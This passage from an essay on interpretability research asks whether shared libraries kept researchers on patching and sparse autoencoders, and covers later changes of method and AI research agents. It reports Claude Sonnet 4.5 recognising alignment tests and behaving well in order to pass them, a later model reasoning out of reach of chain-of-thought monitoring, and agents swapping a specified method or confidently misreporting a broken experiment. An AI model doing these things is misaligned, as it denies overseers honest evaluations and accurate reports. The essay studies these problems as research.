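In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether such a score can rank the worse of two equally large circuits higher. They judged quality separately, by how often each circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. Across circuits that four automatic methods found for four language model tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

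Geng and colleagues attribute the mistaken rankings to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. A circuit can then rank higher because it handles unusual inputs well. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the ranking was persistently wrong, 96 of the rankings reversed.

The choice of replacement can greatly affect how often the score is wrong. In one test on edited versions of a published circuit for completing a date range with a later year, the score misranked 4.4% of the edited pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but 53.4% when they were zeros. With replacements from other prompts, mistakes on the four language model tasks lowered agreement by only about 1 to 4 percentage points on average, so many were close calls. The separate measure of quality also replaces the signals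 outside the circuit, so it can show that two reasonable tests disagree, but not directly which circuit the model uses.

### How long the faults lasted

The table compares the date of each practice's first prominent use with the date of a published correction. Most practices took some time to spread, so these intervals probably overstate how long each fault was widespread before someone exposed it.

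| Fault | Where it lay | First prominent use | Correction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and probability in patching | Method | February 2022 | Zhang and Nanda, September 2023 | 19 months |
| Directions that open unused paths | Method | March 2023 | Makelov and colleagues, November 2023 | 8 months |
| Few comparisons of SAEs with simple baselines | Evaluation | September 2023 | *AxBench*, January 2025 | 16 months |
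| Chat SAEs trained without model replies | Published dictionaries | August 2024 | Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | 7 months |
| Choosing latents for steering by Neuronpedia's labels | Evaluation | January 2025 | *Steering LLMs?*, May 2026 | 16 months |
| Trusting automated interpretability scores | Evaluation | 2023 | Heap and colleagues, 2026 | About 3 years |
| Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone | Evaluation | 2023 | Geng and colleagues, October 2026 | About 3 years |

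The date for Heap and colleagues is that of the conference paper, so other researchers may have known about the problem earlier.

None of these faults is a bug in TransformerLens or SAELens. Software bugs do occur, but they can be easier to catch because a programmer can often write down the right output in advance and check for it. When Hugging Face changed its code, nnterp's tests showed this. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside Gemma, so a faulty score for SAEs is much harder to notice. That may be why two of the evaluation faults lasted longest.

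The delay in comparing sparse autoencoders with baselines is the best evidence for the monoculture charge. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute, so researchers could have run the DeepMind comparison on small models in 2023. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders probably explains the delay better than software does, since SAELens didn't prevent anyone from training a probe.

Sharing also made corrections more useful, as it did with the audit of SAEBench. When Smith and colleagues found a weakness in Gemma Scope's chat SAEs, everyone who had used those SAEs learned something about their own results.

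The people who found the faults had often promoted the methods themselves. Nanda co-wrote both critiques of patching, as well as the DeepMind study, and Chanin audited SAEBench after helping to write it. This suggests that interpretability researchers are fairly willing to criticise their own work. It also means that much of the checking depended on a few people, who could easily have spent their time on something else.

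A published correction doesn't show whether anyone changed their practice, or how many earlier conclusions were wrong. One way to estimate the number of wrong conclusions would be to take a sample of patching papers that used noise, repeat their experiments with swapped tokens, and count how many findings still hold.

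## Have researchers left the default methods?

By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both publicly changed direction, which offers a test of how much the shared libraries had kept researchers using patching and SAEs. If the libraries were the main reason researchers stayed, they should have been slow to switch, and those without engineers to help them should have found it hardest. If they stayed because they believed in the methods, they should have left when they stopped believing, whatever tools they had.

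### Choosing the problem before the method

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues explain why they gave up on complete reverse-engineering, or working out everything a network computes. The team now begins with a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. These goals usually concern future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should show whether they are making progress. They first try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe, and develop something more complex only if these fail.

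Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly corrected for this with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Such a vector v is usually the difference between the activations on the two prompts, and a researcher can subtract it from the residual stream h as the model runs:

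v = a_first − a_second

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time with the vector subtracted. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

Any of the main libraries can do this on an open model in a few lines of code. But only Anthropic could do it on Sonnet 4.5, because the company keeps the model's weights private and no library could have given outsiders access to them.

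Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAE research and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned far more from proxy tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs did worse than ordinary probes. The team had its own software, so SAELens can't have kept it working on SAEs. Having a score that was easy to calculate may have been a bigger reason.

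The team's two main reasons for the wider change of direction are that newer models behave in ways more worth studying and that the ambitious work of the past few years produced less than the team had hoped. Many existing techniques also struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning. Better software would have removed few of these reasons, which concern models and results.

The pragmatic approach could strengthen some defaults. The team limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers should find a proxy task or move on. A researcher with only two weeks will probably choose a method that already has working code. Steering and probing also count as simple partly because libraries have made activations easy to access. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have compared the methods people choose under different time limits.

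### Tan's exit

A year earlier, one researcher, Tan (2024), had reached a similar conclusion in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He describes joining the "SAE bandwagon" after hearing about sparse feature circuits, which are circuits made of SAE latents. He built a tool to visualise these circuits at a hackathon, then worked on extending them during the training phase of Nanda's MATS programme. The results suggested that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. Tan also looked for the circuit that makes Gemma 2B refuse requests, and found little of interest.

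Tan complains more broadly that researchers concentrate on proving that a method is valid when they should be answering a question about the model. He says the John and Mary circuit was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model two years after its publication. If the methods worked well, he argues, researchers would already have mapped many circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters.

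In the alternative, which Tan calls prosaic interpretability, researchers build up an understanding of models from experiments without assuming a theory of how networks store concepts. One example is Owain Evans's research on the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Researchers can study this without hooks by training a model on some facts and asking it questions. Tan moved to this approach by becoming Evans's mentee, and he didn't need a new library to do it.

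Tan also gives personal reasons, including weak motivation for work on basic methods and a lack of good mentorship. He expected the field to become more interesting just as he left. One account can't show what most people experienced. Tan also left mechanistic research altogether rather than switching to another method within it. Software may matter more to people who want to keep studying a model's internals.

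### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition, the method Sharkey is developing, divides a model's weights W into simpler pieces instead of analyzing its activations:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Ideally, the model needs only a few of these pieces for any one input. Suppose a layer's weights store the capitals of 50 countries. If one piece holds only the capital of France, a researcher could delete it without affecting the other 49 capitals. An SAE might show that the model represents France at that point, but not which weights turn "France" into "Paris".

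The default libraries save little work with this method, because their hooks give access to activations, while the method has to learn the pieces by running the model many times with different ones switched off. NDIF's shared servers don't help either, because they block direct access to a model's parameters. Researchers need their own training code and processors. A small team with strong engineers could probably manage this on a small model, but a student with a free notebook would find it much harder than downloading an SAE. If a lack of software and computing power held researchers back, we should expect to see it with this method.

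### Returning to neurons

Neurons are a different case because the tools for studying them already existed. TransformerLens has hook points for them, and Neuronpedia began as a site for explaining single neurons. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers turned away from neurons because networks seemed tangled. The best-known evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it, and SAEs are meant to do the untangling.

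Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence and now thinks the field misread it. He retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the data and size the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

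According to Cammarata, many apparently unrelated responses developed from a single function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on where researchers set the threshold for a weak activation and what they count as one thing.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on another Qwen model. They had AI research agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

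The agents matter because models have so many neurons to describe. GPT-2 Small has 36,864, and a person spending five minutes on each would need about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. The agents may therefore have done more than any change in libraries to make neurons practical to study.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, also returned to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John, much as Neuronpedia's labels can miss what an SAE latent does. A neuron added two unrelated concepts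 at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

Neurons need no extra training or labelled examples, so outsiders should be able to use them with few resources. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They report that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

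Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of their model active for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Eighteen days after they published, an outside test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a complete explanation of what it does may be harder to read.

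Other researchers doubt the larger conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models remains unexplained. Whoever is right, there is evidence that software alone doesn't explain which methods researchers use. For several years they could easily look at neurons but mostly chose not to, because they believed it was pointless.

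### Explaining activations in words

The third alternative is to have a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into text with what the company calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In an SAE the compressed form is a list of latents that someone still has to interpret, but here it is readable text. A fluent description can still be wrong, so researchers need to check it another way.

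This method requires hooks to extract activations, plus the code and computing power to train a language model. Only Anthropic could have trained Claude this way. Outsiders can work with open models, and ARENA already teaches students about activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. Neuronpedia's new engine also runs a method of this kind.

Some new methods come with the same conveniences that helped SAEs spread. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, which shows which concepts a model is representing at its middle layers. An earlier lens averaged measurements over many token positions, some very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. The researchers released the code, ready-made lenses and a demo on Neuronpedia, a website where people can also learn about SAEs.

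### SAE research continued

Research on SAEs continued despite this. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest collection of SAEs, in the same month as its pragmatic essay, and Conmy and McDougall worked on both. In June 2026 Anthropic published notes by members of its fellowship programme on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. Other researchers kept using published dictionaries, including those in Gemma Scope 2. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools, and noted that few tools used neurons.

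Researchers may have used SAEs because it was convenient, since others had already trained the dictionaries. But those who agree with Google DeepMind that SAEs are good for discovery also have a sound reason to use them. Papers also appear months after the work begins, so some published in 2025 reflect choices researchers made before the disappointing results came out.

### Did well-staffed laboratories move first?

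Google DeepMind reduced its SAE research in March 2025, and Goodfire made its case for neurons in October 2026. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team used to focus on decomposing models into understandable parts. It now puts more effort into work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its writing.

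This sequence would fit a field in which laboratories have the resources to build new tools and everyone else uses what is available. However, Tan left before any of these announcements, and Tigges and colleagues cite a series of researchers who kept studying neurons throughout the SAE years. Laboratories' changes of direction are also easier to notice, because laboratories announce them in widely read essays and students who switch methods usually don't announce it at all. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may no longer be enough to catch problems.

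No one has published a count of the methods that laboratories and outsiders used in 2025 and 2026, so the question remains open. *Mechanist* (August 2026) describes a database that may make such a count possible. It covers about 13,000 papers and blog posts on how AI models work, labelled by method and linked to authors and institutions, so researchers could use it to calculate each group's share of SAE studies by year. A language model assigned the labels, and human checks of 100 records found them over 90% accurate. However, the blog posts come mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, so a count would miss many posts by independent researchers and other companies.

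### When AI agents write the experiments

AI agents could make leaving a library much easier. Saving five lines of code matters little when an agent can write the code in seconds with or without the library, and an agent can also add hooks to an unusual model. But an agent still gets its idea of a suitable experiment from sources such as its training data, instructions or tools.

The Mechanist agent receives 32 methods in eleven families, each with working code, instructions and advice about common failures. The families include probing, dictionary learning, circuit discovery and causal attribution, which covers patching. This is a wider choice than a TransformerLens tutorial offers, but it doesn't include parameter decomposition or training a language model to describe activations in words. The developers could add both, but until they do, a user's agent will have much less help with them.

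Mechanist's developers tested it by giving it the main claims of 16 recent papers and asking it to design and run experiments checking them, without access to the papers or their code. They gave the same task to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and AI Scientist, an older research system. Three human experts scored the results. Mechanist received 83.3% for experimental design and 92.2% for execution, and its scores in all four categories were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's. Two language models also ranked Mechanist first overall, by smaller margins.

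One comparison suggests that AI agents have default methods of their own. An experiment required Recursive Feature Machines, a way of learning directions for steering. Mechanist used this method, but Claude Code substituted Contrastive Activation Addition, which makes a steering vector from contrasting prompts. Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. The substitution was a mistake because the experiment specified the method, though in open-ended research, starting with the simpler method might have been good practice. This is a single example from Mechanist's developers, so it doesn't show how often agents make such substitutions.

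The developers also measured the variety of ideas each system proposed. They converted each of n hypotheses into a vector h_i that represents its meaning, found the average vector c, and calculated the mean distance from it:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖h_i − c‖

Mechanist's hypotheses were less varied without the database of papers, and their variety stopped growing sooner as the system proposed more of them. An agent that relies only on its training may therefore explore a narrower range of questions. The measure of variety reflects differences in wording and topic, so two hypotheses that score as very different could still call for the same method.

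Mechanist's case studies offer evidence both for and against a move away from the default methods. In one, the agent studied how attention heads that track people's beliefs form during training, a kind of question that TransformerLens made only slightly easier. Switching off one head in Pythia-1B cut the model's accuracy from 86% to 34% when reporting what another person believes. But the agent worked on Pythia and OLMo because their developers had published checkpoints. In another study, it searched the labels of an existing SAE for a DNA model, and many human researchers also reuse existing SAEs.

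### Instruction files

Nous Research offers an optional instruction file that tells AI agents how to use SAELens. Orchestra Research, which wrote the file, calls SAELens the "primary library" for SAEs. It directs agents to TransformerLens for basic activation analysis, and to pyvene or TransformerLens for causal experiments. All three main workflows in the file use GPT-2 Small.

The file also recommends SAELens for analyzing features related to deception, bias and harmful content. It doesn't mention linear probes, although they detected harmful requests better than SAEs did in Google DeepMind's tests. An agent that follows the file could therefore leave out the same comparison that critics found missing from human research. It is unknown whether agents do this, but a researcher could test it by giving the same question to several copies of an agent, half of them with the file, and comparing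 the methods each half chooses.

### Claude's attempt to improve SAEs

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to work on SAE design overnight. In each cycle, Claude thought of an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. The SAEs had to recover 16,384 known features from artificial activations, so Claude could measure its success exactly. Training each SAE took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

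The main score was F1, which combines precision P (how often a latent is right when it activates) with recall R (how much of a feature's activity it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best SAE score before the trial was 0.88, which a latent with 90% precision and 86% recall would get, for example. Claude reached 0.95 by morning. It reached 0.97, the same as a supervised probe, within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin.

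Two of the five successful changes were Claude's own ideas. The more important one adapted a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary SAE chooses its latents in one step, whereas Claude's version checks what the first attempt failed to reconstruct and uses this to adjust the choice:

z′ = z + 0.3 · W_enc(x − x̂)

Here z holds the latents' strengths before the SAE selects the largest, and x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. The other three changes came from Chanin's suggestions or existing code. Two weeks earlier, Bart Bussmann had separately given Claude agents the same task. Those agents found a different solution, which scored 0.989 by dropping latents that don't help the reconstruction.

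A commenter objected that many gains from automated research may be noise, because an agent can try far more ideas than a person and keep whichever scores best. If 50 ideas have no real effect but scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of them will still look about 0.022 better on average. Luck alone probably can't explain the rise from 0.88 to 0.97, which would require runs about four times as noisy. A more likely problem, which Chanin also suspects, is that Claude fitted its design too closely to one artificial test.

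Tests on real language models have been inconclusive. At its original strength, Claude's adjustment seemed to make SAEs fail, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. Evaluating one change properly with SAEBench can cost more than $1,000 in computing, and a design can improve on TPP while getting worse on SCR. Chanin's audit recommends abandoning both metrics.

Chanin also noticed that Claude kept building on the first ideas that seemed to work and needed encouragement to try something completely different. Once, a bug meant that an experiment tested nothing, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. The task was to improve SAEs, which didn't require Claude to test whether another method would be better. So an agent can bring in a forgotten idea from another field and still leave the default method in place.

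### A tool for writing adapters

Agents could also make researchers less likely to leave TransformerLens. When Larson announced version 3.0 in April 2026, development had begun on a tool that uses Claude to connect new models to the library. A contributor would supply a model's architecture name from Hugging Face, and Claude would draft the adapter. Existing tests compare each adapter's output with the original model's, so contributors could catch many of Claude's mistakes. Larson hopes to automate the whole process eventually.

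Slow support for new models had been one of the strongest reasons to use something else. If the tool works well, researchers could keep their patching code when they move to a new model. They would also keep the ready-made scans and tutorials that favour patching, so they might still ask many of the same questions about newer models.
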